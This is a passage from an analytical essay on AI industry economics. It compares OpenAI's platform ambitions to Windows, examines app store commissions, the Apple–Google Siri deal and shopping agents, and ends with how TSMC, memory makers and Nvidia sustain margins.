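| Microsoft, year to June 1997 | $11.4 billion | 90% | 45% | $3.5 billion |
| Intel, 1997 | $25.1 billion | 60% | 39% | $6.9 billion |
| Dell, year to February 1998 | $12.3 billion | 22% | 11% | $0.9 billion |

Dell, one of the most successful PC makers, earned about a quarter of Microsoft's profit on slightly higher sales. Thompson says Microsoft captured more value than anyone else. That is true of margins in 1997, but Intel's profit was twice as large that year, and Microsoft's didn't clearly exceed Intel's until the early 2000s. Intel also had to spend about $4.5 billion on factories and equipment in 1997, roughly nine times as much as Microsoft.

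Intel did so well partly because IBM's second source, AMD, fell behind. A second supplier keeps a component cheap only while it can match the first supplier's latest product. Intel refused to give AMD the design of its 386 processor, which it launched in 1985, and AMD didn't bring out its own version until 1991. IBM could no longer force Intel to share the design, since Compaq had started selling 386 computers before IBM did.

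### Thompson's case for OpenAI

Thompson wrote that OpenAI was "making a play to be the Windows of AI". He prefers this comparison to one with the iPhone because Windows had almost the whole market, whereas Apple makes its own devices and never tried to serve every buyer, which left room for Android to become larger.

No company today could bring customers to OpenAI the way IBM brought them to Microsoft. Thompson therefore thinks a new platform has to start as a hugely popular product and attract developers once it has users. In October 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users call up other companies' apps during a conversation, for example to have Canva design a poster or Zillow show homes for sale in Pittsburgh. The outside companies have to make these apps work well. If they stay out, Thompson writes, "they simply will not exist for ChatGPT users." According to PC Gamer's *Kiss goodbye to your smartphone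 OS*, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wanted it to become "more like an operating system", with music streaming and travel booking left to other firms.

Thompson sees the same strategy in OpenAI's chip purchases. That month, OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AI chips from AMD, and AMD puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt. In return, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. It gains that right in stages as it installs the chips, provided AMD's share price also rises. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a larger deal with Nvidia, the dominant and very profitable seller of AI chips. Thompson compares the AMD deal to IBM's demand for a second source, and expects it to weaken Nvidia's pricing power if OpenAI's software becomes what everyone builds on.

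AMD's role in the PC was easier, though, because it made Intel's design under licence and its chips ran the same programs. Its AI chips are a different design from Nvidia's, so OpenAI has to adapt its software to them. TSMC manufactures chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so the deal gives OpenAI a second chip designer without adding a second manufacturer.

OpenAI's position in 2025 looks at least as much like IBM's as like Microsoft's. IBM had the users in 1981 and still lost most of the profit, which counts against Thompson's conclusion that "the company who has the users has the ultimate power". Microsoft won because programs wouldn't run without its operating system. So OpenAI needs more than a large number of users. Those users have to stay with ChatGPT, developers have to feel they can't avoid it, and their apps have to work less well in other chatbots.

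### ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when Thompson wrote. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that it was nearing a billion in July 2026, a number OpenAI had aimed to reach by the end of 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion at its developer conference in September (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

Google counts monthly users of its Gemini app. *紧追ChatGPT，谷歌Gemini应用已拥有9.5亿月活跃用户* (IT之家, 2026) gives the figures up to July, and *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品* (赵) gives the August figure and ChatGPT's total for February.

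| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million |
| July 2026 | about 1 billion | 950 million |
| August 2026 | – | 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | – |

Google counts people who use Gemini at least once a month, while OpenAI counts only those who use ChatGPT at least once a week, so ChatGPT is further ahead than the table suggests. Even so, its market share fell below 50% for the first time by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). By comparison, Jackson found that Windows had at least 95% of its market.

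These totals also don't show how many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini. A PC owner in 1997 rarely had a second operating system, whereas anyone with a phone can install both apps. ChatGPT could keep nearly all its users and still have little control over them if developers can reach the same people through Gemini.

Google also has an advantage that Microsoft's rivals lacked, because it controls Android. As 赵 points out, the large majority of Gemini's users come from Android, and only a little over 100 million are on Apple's iOS. Google can put Gemini in front of Android users without first persuading them to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI, by contrast, reaches phone users through an app on systems owned by Apple and Google, which set the terms for apps.

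### Whether developers have to come

OpenAI had already tried to build an app store. In November 2023 it let users make "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and in January 2024 it opened the GPT Store to list them. By then users had made more than 3 million. But many were little more than a page of instructions, which their makers could paste into another chatbot. OpenAI promised to pay creators whose GPTs people used, and began with a trial for a small group in the United States. The store never became a significant source of income for developers.

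Microsoft kept old DOS programs running on Windows for decades, which made it safer to spend money on writing them. OpenAI did close to the opposite with custom GPTs. Its release notes (OpenAI, 2026) show that on 26 October it stopped affected Enterprise customers from making new ones and told them to build plugins instead. Existing custom GPTs have retirement dates.

The apps that Thompson described are more substantial, because they connect ChatGPT to a company's service. OpenAI released the Apps SDK, a toolkit for building them, in October 2025. Six months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 apps but called the start sluggish. Users had trouble finding the apps, and partner companies had limited what the apps could do.

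Modern Retail's *Retailers are rushing to build AI apps* (2026) counted almost 900 ChatGPT apps at the start of May, more than 500 of them added within a month, and 353 equivalent "connectors" for Anthropic's Claude. But Dimitri Ewald, whose company Alpic builds such apps, said few people used them, and few of those who did bought anything. A shopper who asked ChatGPT for make-up advice wouldn't see Sephora's app unless they had already found and installed it. Some retailers built apps mainly because their competitors had.

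Jason Goldberg of the advertising group Publicis pointed out that a retailer has to promote its own app, and asked why it would do that on a platform whose owner could remove the app. Retailers also held back checkout, the most valuable part of the transaction. Some hadn't wanted OpenAI overseeing it, and OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout, which let users pay inside ChatGPT, after weak sales.

In September 2026, OpenAI addressed some of these complaints. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes full apps inside ChatGPT that the chatbot can recommend automatically during a conversation. Adobe is among the companies that can offer software this way, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). Automatic recommendations should help users find apps, but they also give OpenAI more of the control over which companies get customers that worried the merchants.

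Another of the September changes, which lets ChatGPT subscribers use their plan's allowance in other companies' apps, may matter more. An application firm no longer pays for model use that its customers' allowances cover, so it could have a much better gross margin and would have a reason to build on OpenAI's models first. That incentive is closer to Microsoft's hold over developers than a directory listing is, although the program has started very small, with about 15 partners.

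Developers may also matter less than they did for Windows. PC Gamer asks why a sufficiently clever chatbot would need special apps when it could use a company's website as a person does. Users would then get the service without the company doing any work for OpenAI, but OpenAI would have less chance to negotiate a share of the sale.

### Apps that work in more than one chatbot

ChatGPT differs most from Windows in how easily an app can move to a competing platform. ChatGPT apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. A property site, for example, runs an MCP server that offers a tool called "search homes" and lists the details the tool needs, such as a city and a maximum price. When a user asks for homes in Pittsburgh, the chatbot picks the tool and sends the details, and the server returns matching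 homes. Claude can call the same server in the same way, so the company doesn't have to write its search tool twice.

The standard now also covers part of what the user sees. Developer notes from OpenAI (2026) describe how ChatGPT passes information to an app's on-screen panel through MCP Apps, a shared extension of the protocol. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example, with 9 million users and 1 million, where adapting the program costs $100,000 instead of $1 million.

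Jackson found that Microsoft feared a similar threat in the 1990s from Netscape's web browser and the programming language Java, because developers could write programs for them that would run on any operating system. Microsoft responded with its own version of Java, which included features that worked only on Windows. Programs that used those features worked better on Windows but could not run on other operating systems.

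OpenAI could get a similar result by adding useful features that other chatbots lack. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026) lists some candidates from September, including a permanent place in ChatGPT's sidebar and viewers for a company's own file types. But OpenAI is also adopting a proposed MCP standard for events, which would let a new task on a project board start work in ChatGPT automatically. So far it is building on the shared standard at least as much as outside it, and a company that has built a good ChatGPT app has already done most of the work of building a Claude connector.

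### Microsoft's own claim

Many companies keep their documents, email and staff permissions in Microsoft's products. Narayanan and Kapur single out Microsoft as a danger to AI labs that move into workplace software, because it already has the distribution and customer relationships.

Microsoft can also bundle AI with Office, selling the two together for less than they would cost separately. Suppose a company needs only one AI assistant and would pay up to $30 a month per employee for OpenAI's, or up to $25 for a weaker one from Microsoft. If Microsoft adds its assistant to Office for an extra $5, the company comes out $20 ahead per employee. To offer as good a deal, OpenAI has to charge $10 or less for a product the company values at $30.

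Google has cut the price of AI in a similar way. Until January 2025, businesses paid $12 a month per user for a standard office subscription and another $20 for Gemini. Google then included Gemini in the subscription and raised its price by $2, to $14. That same month, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to American consumers' Office subscriptions and raised the price by $3 a month.

But bundling doesn't guarantee that people will choose the product. Microsoft has sold Copilot to businesses as a $30 extra, and in January 2026 it reported 15 million paid seats, compared with more than 450 million business subscriptions to Office. Regulators can also intervene. In 2025, Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would sell Office without Teams, its chat and meeting software, at a lower price, after its rival Slack complained about the bundle.

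OpenAI is meanwhile moving in the other direction. Shipper reports that it has launched its own programs for documents, slides and spreadsheets inside ChatGPT.

### What Nadella has argued

In *Satya Nadella*, from November 2025, Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive why the model companies wouldn't take all the margin as their models learned to do days of work alone. Nadella replied that a model company "may have a winner's curse" because it pays for the hard research, and then others copy the result or get close enough. He expects that there will always be a fairly capable open model. A company with good data and good "scaffolding", the software that supplies a model with information and tools, could train that model further. Harvey did roughly this in 2026 when it made Tenet from Kimi K3.

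Nadella also said bluntly that if a model company charges too much, firms that build tools on its model will replace it. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already has an "auto" setting that chooses a model for each task. Microsoft is in an unusually strong position with OpenAI. Nadella said it would have access to OpenAI's models for seven more years, and Winnerman's *The Layer War* describes that access as royalty-free through 2032. Microsoft can therefore put an OpenAI model inside Excel without paying OpenAI's usual price per token.

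Nadella's interviewers had good objections. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, pointed out that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from below 40% to above 60% during 2025, while open models and rival labs kept improving. He also noted that GitHub Copilot's share of the coding assistant market had fallen from well over half to under a quarter in a year. That shouldn't have happened if owning the place where people work were enough. Nadella answered that the market had grown so much that a smaller share was still worth more.

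Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen when a model can use a computer as well as a person can. Such a model could work in Excel without Microsoft's help, or move a customer's files to a different product. Nadella thinks agents will still need storage, security and an identity within the customer's company, and that Microsoft can charge for each agent as it now charges for each user. That would preserve Microsoft's revenue only if agents can't easily use another vendor's storage and security.

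Nadella also conceded that the contest would be over if one model were used everywhere and learned continuously from all the data it saw. He doesn't expect that, because different models already do well in different fields and countries.

He returned to this danger on 14 June 2026 in an essay called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", much of which is reprinted in climateerinvest's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). He warned that companies everywhere were "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see", and predicted that this would be politically unacceptable. He proposed that each company keep its own data, tests and training methods so that it can replace a general-purpose model without losing what its AI systems have learned about the business. Nolan's *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (2026) reports that he told businesses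 a month later that they were paying for AI twice, the second time with their know-how.

In the interview, Nadella forecasts that model companies will struggle to keep any profit because others can copy them, but in the essay he says they might take nearly everything. Both forecasts lead to the same advice, to avoid depending on one model, and Microsoft sells the tools for that. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, notes how well the argument suits Microsoft but still thinks it is probably right. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would share in the gains if models became very profitable. Nadella's arguments are a good guide to how Microsoft intends to bargain with the labs, but they aren't independent evidence that it will succeed.

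### Pricing power under each version

If Thompson is right, OpenAI's pricing power will come much more from ChatGPT than from its API. It could raise subscription prices without losing many users, charge companies for access to those users, and get better terms from chip suppliers. Other labs' products would be like OS/2, good but supported by developers late or not at all. Signs of this would be important apps that work properly only in ChatGPT, and users who stay when Gemini has a better model. The record up to late 2026 shows that ChatGPT has many users, but not that developers or users depend on it in these ways.

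If Microsoft or Google holds the position in AI that Windows held in PCs, model developers are component suppliers, and their prospects are much like those of suppliers to the clouds. Most PC components earned thin margins because computer makers could switch suppliers. Intel, also a component supplier, kept a 60% gross margin because its rivals were usually a generation behind. A lab could do as well as long as Microsoft has no equally good replacement for its model. The lab could then charge more than the price of the next-best model, by roughly what the difference in quality is worth to Microsoft's customers.

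## iOS and Android: charging for access to the customer

Microsoft earned most of its Windows money by selling licences to computer makers. Apple doesn't license iOS, the iPhone's operating system, to anyone, and Google gives phone makers Android without a licence fee. Both companies take a share of what other firms earn from phone users. A model developer could likewise take a share of what other firms earn from users of its assistant, or it could become one of the firms that pay.

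### How a phone platform earns

Apple's standard commission is 30% on digital goods and subscriptions sold inside iPhone apps. The rate drops to 15% after a subscriber's first year, and small developers pay 15% from the start. Google long charged similar rates on Android, with 15% for subscriptions. In March 2026, while settling a lawsuit with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Google announced that it would cut its rates to 20% on most in-app purchases and 10% on subscriptions. Developers that use Google's payment system in the US, Britain and most of Europe pay another 5%.

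Neither Apple nor Google takes a commission on physical goods. A shop that makes $5 on a $100 pair of shoes can't pay a $30 commission, but a game company can pay that on a $100 sale because an extra copy of a digital item costs it almost nothing.

Apple can collect its commission because it controls installation and payment. In most countries, the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an iPhone app. For years, Apple also required apps to use its payment system for digital goods and stopped them from telling users about lower prices elsewhere. Android users can install apps from other sources, but most use Google's store, which comes preinstalled.

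The other large source of income is payment for default placement. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that it had paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks $26.3 billion in 2021, largely to be the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. A Google witness said Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches in its Safari browser, which implies those searches brought in about $56 billion.

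iPhone owners can change their search engine in a few taps, but few do. Google estimated in 2020 that it would lose 60–80% of its iPhone searches if Apple replaced it as the default. So Apple could charge a great deal for a setting that cost it almost nothing to provide. Such payments help to explain why Apple's gross margin in its 2025 financial year was about 75% on services but only about 37% on devices.

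In 2025, Mehta let the payments continue but limited default contracts to one year and banned exclusive deals for both search and the Gemini app. Google can pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but not to keep ChatGPT off the phone. Both sides appealed.

### A $20 subscription sold on an iPhone

When a lab sells subscriptions through an iPhone app, Apple treats it like any other app developer. On a $20 monthly subscription, a 30% commission gives Apple $6 and leaves the lab $14. At 15%, Apple gets $3 and the lab $17. If serving the subscriber costs the lab $8 a month, its gross profit before commission is $12, so a 30% commission takes half of that profit and a 15% commission takes a quarter. To keep $20 after a 30% commission, the lab would have to charge $28.57.

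The lab can avoid this by sending users to its own website to pay, but Apple and Epic have fought for years over what Apple can charge for that link. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's case against Apple but ordered it to let developers link to other ways to pay. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) describes what followed. Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged 27% on purchases within seven days of a user tapping one, or 12% for small developers and second-year subscriptions. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court for this and banned any commission on linked purchases.

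An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025, but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. Once Gonzalez Rogers approves a rate, Apple may charge for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15%, with 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small developers, while Epic says the rate should be zero.

The table uses the same subscription and assumes that a card payment on the lab's website costs 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate.

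| Where the user pays | Apple's commission | Card fee | Lab keeps | After $8 serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the app, first year (30%) | $6.00 | – | $14.00 | $6.00 |
| In the app, after a year (15%) | $3.00 | – | $17.00 | $9.00 |
| Web link, current US rule (0%) | $0 | $0.88 | $19.12 | $11.12 |
| Web link, Apple's proposal (15%) | $3.00 | $0.88 | $16.12 | $8.12 |
| Web link, Apple's proposal for renewals (10%) | $2.00 | $0.88 | $17.12 | $9.12 |
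| Web link, Apple's 2024 rule (27%) | $5.40 | $0.88 | $13.72 | $5.72 |

Under the 2024 rule, a lab would have earned less from a new subscriber who followed a link to pay on its website than from one who paid through Apple, and hardly any developers applied to use such links. The current rule is worth $5.12 a month to the lab for each new subscriber who uses the link, but Indie Tooling notes that apps must still offer Apple's payment system alongside it, and many users will choose whichever takes fewer taps.

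The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027 and will probably decide by the middle of the year whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for something the original order didn't mention. Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order* reports Apple's argument that courts shouldn't punish it for violating the order's "spirit". Tsai (2026), in *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*, quotes a prediction that the 27% and 12% rates would return if Apple won. If Apple loses, it could still get a fee, but one based on its costs.

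Commissions matter much less to a lab that sells mainly to businesses, because API sales don't go through an app store. The lab also pays no commission when a consumer subscribes on a computer and then signs in on a phone. It pays the full 30% only on new subscribers who pay inside the app, though a consumer product could have many of them.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

Apple also decides how easily its users come across a lab's product. In December 2024, it connected ChatGPT to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, so that Siri could forward questions it couldn't answer. Neither company paid the other, according to press reports at the time. OpenAI stood to gain users, some of whom might subscribe.

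ChatGPT's integration with Siri disappointed OpenAI. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) describes a court filing in which OpenAI complained about the results, and notes that users had to go through several steps to turn the feature on. OpenAI had considered suing Apple, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026). But the filing comes from a case in which Elon Musk's AI company accuses Apple and OpenAI of conspiring against competitors, so OpenAI has a reason to play down the deal's value.

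Apple then gave ChatGPT an even smaller role. Siri used to suggest ChatGPT for requests the chatbot might help with, but in the 2026 version of macOS, ChatGPT answers only when the user asks for it by name, according to MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026). Apple could reduce the number of questions ChatGPT received without removing it, by improving Siri and ending these suggestions.

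Apple has also considered letting other chatbots integrate with Siri. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this could bring Apple more commission on AI subscriptions. Pritchard's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (2026) pointed out that the feature was missing from Apple's June announcements. In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that test versions of the software contained code for replacing Siri with a rival. If Apple releases the feature, labs will reach iPhone users more easily but will also have to compete with one another in a menu that Apple designs.

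### Siri on Google's models

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Their joint statement gives no price. The agreement is a good test of the phone comparison because Google has one of the best models and Apple has the customers.

Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for the technology behind the new Siri. MacRumors' *Here's How Much Apple is Paying Google to Power the New Siri* (2025) compares this with the $20 billion that Google paid Apple for search placement in 2022. On those figures, Google pays about 20 times as much for access to iPhone users as Apple pays for the Siri technology.

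The ratio exaggerates Apple's strength, though. Google can afford $20 billion because it shows ads next to search results and keeps nearly two thirds of the revenue. Siri requests bring Google no advertising revenue, and running a model costs money. The two payments also cover different amounts of work, since Apple runs much of the new system on its own hardware. Still, $1 billion is less than 1% of Google Cloud's current annual sales, so the fee doesn't show that a leading model developer can charge a company with Apple's customers very much.

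Apple also had other possible suppliers. It tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, and the agreement isn't exclusive, according to an unnamed source in TechBriefly (2026). Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg figure in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*. If Apple thought the two were equally good, Google could have asked for almost $1.5 billion and still won. Google may have accepted less because it makes its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic pays other companies for much of its computing. The Financial Times described the agreement as a cloud-computing contract, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, so Google may also be earning money on computing time.

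Google gets a fee from Apple but no new Gemini users, because Apple keeps the customer. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, says the company uses no code from the Gemini app and doesn't rely on Google Search for facts. Apple's System Orchestrator software decides which model gets each request, and another Apple service finds answers about current events. Users see Siri throughout, and Apple says that neither it nor anyone else can read the data users send to its AI servers.

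### Can Apple change supplier?

Apple has dropped Google before, replacing Google's maps on the iPhone with its own in 2012. Apple's maps were so poor at first that the company's chief executive apologised and suggested that people try competitors' apps. But Apple kept its maps as the default and improved them, and most iPhone buyers stayed with the iPhone.

Replacing Gemini would be harder for some parts of Siri than for others. Apple describes five models that it built with Google. Two run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Two more run on servers with Apple's own chips. Once Apple has these models, it can answer a request without buying tokens from another company.

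Only the fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. It handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software. Apple's graders were about 10% more satisfied with its text answers than with those of the best text model on Apple's own servers. If Google withdrew, Siri would probably get noticeably worse at hard tasks but still handle most simple ones, provided the contract lets Apple keep using the other four models.

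Those four models also depend on Google. Apple refined them using the outputs of the best Gemini models, through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers. In their January statement, the companies went further and said that Apple's models are based on Gemini. To improve them without Google, Apple would need another strong model to learn from or a much better one of its own, which it could get over a couple of years but not in a week.

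In *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026), Olson takes the opposite view of who has the advantage, arguing that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google makes Android and its own phones, so it could save its best models for them or ask for much more money at renewal. Apple seems to see some of this danger. Gemini was meant to be a stopgap until Apple's own systems were ready, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Reuters' *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri*. In November 2026, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, reportedly pressed Federighi for a more ambitious AI plan (Levytam, 2026, *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*).

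For now, Apple's position looks stronger than Google's. Apple can turn to OpenAI or Anthropic at renewal, while Google has no other way to get its models into Siri. That would change if Gemini moved well ahead of every other model and people started choosing phones based on their assistants.

Google's dealings with Samsung and Apple show that which company pays depends on whose product the user sees. A Google executive testified in the search case that Google has paid Samsung a monthly fee since January 2025 to put the Gemini app on its phones. Samsung's customers use Gemini under Google's name, so Google can sell them subscriptions. Siri's users remain Apple's customers, so Apple pays Google.

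| Arrangement | Whose product the user sees | Who pays | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search in Safari | Google's | Google pays Apple | $20 billion in 2022 |
| Gemini app on Samsung phones | Google's | Google pays Samsung | Not public |
| Gemini technology in Siri | Apple's | Apple pays Google | About $1 billion a year |
| ChatGPT in Siri | OpenAI's, on request | Neither | – |

### The assistant as gatekeeper

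If people shop through an AI lab's assistant, the lab could charge shops much as Apple charges app developers. OpenAI charged merchants using Shopify's software 4% of each sale made through Instant Checkout, which it has since abandoned. It has also sold ads in ChatGPT since February 2026.

Shopping fees have a much lower ceiling than the App Store's 30%, because most of the price of a physical product goes on making and delivering it. Suppose a shop makes $30 on a $100 order before marketing costs. If ChatGPT brings it a customer who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the shop comes out ahead if the fee is below $30. If the customer asked for that shop by name, the shop gains nothing by paying, unless it fears that ChatGPT would recommend someone else. Amazon, which has far more shoppers ready to buy than ChatGPT, charges independent sellers 8–15% in most categories.

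A company may also have to pay for the content its assistant needs. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple pays news publishers for material in Siri's answers from a fixed pool, divided according to use. Apple decides the size of the pool, but it still has to pay because publishers have recent reporting that its models lack.

Personal AI agents could make assistants much stronger gatekeepers. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). An agent that chooses the shop and places the order has more influence over the sale than an app in ChatGPT's directory.

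Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in about six weeks (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI earns subscription revenue from Dots users. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it can afford to offer an agent cheaply if that helps it sell ads or earn fees from shops.

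### Who can block an agent

Phone makers can block part of what an agent does. Apple keeps iPhone apps separate, so an ordinary app can't read another app's messages or press its buttons, but Siri can use actions inside apps, search the owner's personal content and see what is on the screen. Dots get around some of these limits by working through online accounts, and Apple can't easily stop an agent on OpenAI's servers from ordering groceries on a website. But the companies that run the accounts can also restrict agents, as Google does by deciding which outside programs may read a Gmail inbox.

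Meta, which promotes its own assistant, has used such control against rival chatbots. In January 2026, it barred general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's service for businesses. After European regulators threatened to intervene, Meta offered to readmit the chatbots in Europe for a fee.

Shops can resist too, especially large ones. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that could shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same rights as the person it works for. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, because the customers had given permission but Amazon hadn't. An appeals court paused the order within days.

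Amazon has a lot to lose from shopping agents, since it earned $56 billion from advertising in 2024 and agents don't need to look at ads. A small shop is in a weaker position because if it blocks Dots, the agent can buy a similar product from a competitor. Agents will probably be able to charge small sellers well before they can charge Amazon.

### When different firms own the phone, the assistant and the model

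Suppose a startup sells a $20-a-month assistant on the iPhone and runs it on Anthropic's models. In a new subscriber's first year, Apple takes $6 a month. If the startup's model bill for that subscriber is $8 a month, it has $6 left to pay its staff and find customers. It can't easily raise the price, because it competes with Siri, which Apple includes with the phone. If the subscriber uses the assistant twice as much, the model bill rises to $16 and the startup loses $2 a month on that subscriber, while Apple still gets $6.

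Like Harvey, the startup can switch to a cheaper model, but it can't move its customers to a different phone. The phone comparison therefore predicts that the company that controls the phone platform will do best. As with suppliers to the clouds, the model developer's margin depends on how far its model is ahead of rivals. Apple's $1 billion deal with Google fits this prediction, but it is only one deal, and its price comes from unnamed sources.

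A lab with its own popular assistant should do better than one that only supplies models, because it keeps the startup's share as well as its own. It would still pay commission on subscriptions sold in the app and depend on Apple and Google for access to the rest of the phone. These constraints give OpenAI a reason to want its own hardware. In 2025 it agreed to buy io, the device company co-founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion.

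The prediction could fail if agents do most of their work through websites and online accounts. People would then need a phone mainly to give instructions, which they could do just as well from a laptop or a pair of glasses. Apple would lose much of its power to charge for access to users, and whoever holds the user's accounts, payment details and history would be in the strongest position. One early sign would be Apple paying a lab to keep the lab's assistant on the iPhone, whereas in search Google pays Apple.

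## Semiconductors: margins that depend on staying a generation ahead

A company that supplies models for someone else's product can charge for whatever its model does better than the next best one. Some chip companies have earned their margins this way for decades. Intel kept its margins high in the PC era because its rivals were usually a generation behind. In 2026, TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia are all earning very high margins from the AI boom, but for different reasons, not all of which could apply to a model developer.

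### TSMC has few rivals at the leading edge

TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, including Apple, AMD and Nvidia. Its gross margin was 66.4% on revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). A year earlier, TSMC reported a margin of 59.5%. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, has a label in nanometers, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. Nodes of 7 nanometers and below brought in 79% of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs it makes chips on.

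Samsung and Intel are TSMC's only competitors for this work at the newest nodes, and neither comes close to its volume. When an analyst asked about them in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who runs the company, replied that there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a new node, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. He added that customers can't switch quickly either, because they have to learn a manufacturer's process, make test chips and plan capacity together.

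A competitor trying to match today's best node will therefore probably reach volume production after TSMC has moved on to the next one. TSMC has budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026 to stay ahead.

TSMC could charge more than it does. Wei said that customers wouldn't survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold price rise, and that TSMC wants them to succeed. S&P Global (2026) found that TSMC's second-quarter earnings beat expectations mainly because of volume, while average wafer prices were lower than analysts had forecast.

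### Three memory makers, boom and bust

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the memory that holds whatever a processor is working on. Their products follow common standards, so a server maker can approve parts from all three and buy from whichever is cheapest.

Wei said on the same call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Three years earlier, memory was a terrible business. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year to August 2023, with a gross margin of minus 9%. In its worst quarter, when it wrote down the value of unsold chips, the margin was about minus 33%.

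*AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), reports that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. A seller with an 86% margin charges about seven times its direct cost. At one sixth of that price and the same cost, its margin would be 16%. Memory makers sell many products under different contracts, but a price rise of that size could account for nearly all of the improvement in their margins without any technical lead.

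The boom also tends to produce the next bust. A memory factory takes years to build, so companies that start building during a shortage may all finish at about the same time. Like a lab with spare compute, each then has a reason to sell at nearly any price.

Memory chips complicate Amodei's forecast that three or four AI model developers will earn decent margins because entry is expensive. DRAM has had three large producers since 2013, and entry is extremely expensive, yet one of the three had to sell below cost for a year. Amodei could reply that margins are good on average, since Micron's annual gross margin averaged about 34% from 2018 to 2025, which is within the range that a Cournot model can produce. But a lab committed to years of compute contracts has to stay solvent through the bad years to earn that average.

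### Nvidia adds software

Nvidia's gross margin rose from 57% in the year to January 2023, just before AI demand took off, to 75% two years later. Nishball and colleagues expect the company to aim for a margin in the mid-70s on its Rubin systems, which were due in the second half of 2026.

Part of this comes from fast chips and part from CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to write code for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and its users have written a large collection of ready-made programs with it, many of them tuned to particular chips. Most AI researchers work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that also runs on AMD's and Google's chips. But a company that serves a model to millions of people needs faster, lower-level code, and it has to rewrite and retest much of that code if it switches to another company's chips.

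The cost of switching chips matters less to a very large buyer. Suppose moving to another chip costs $30 million in engineering and then cuts the chip bill by 20%. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips needs 18 months to recover the cost. By then, Nvidia has probably released something better. A company that spends $10 billion a year recovers it in less than a week. Google and Amazon have gone further and designed their own AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside Nvidia's.

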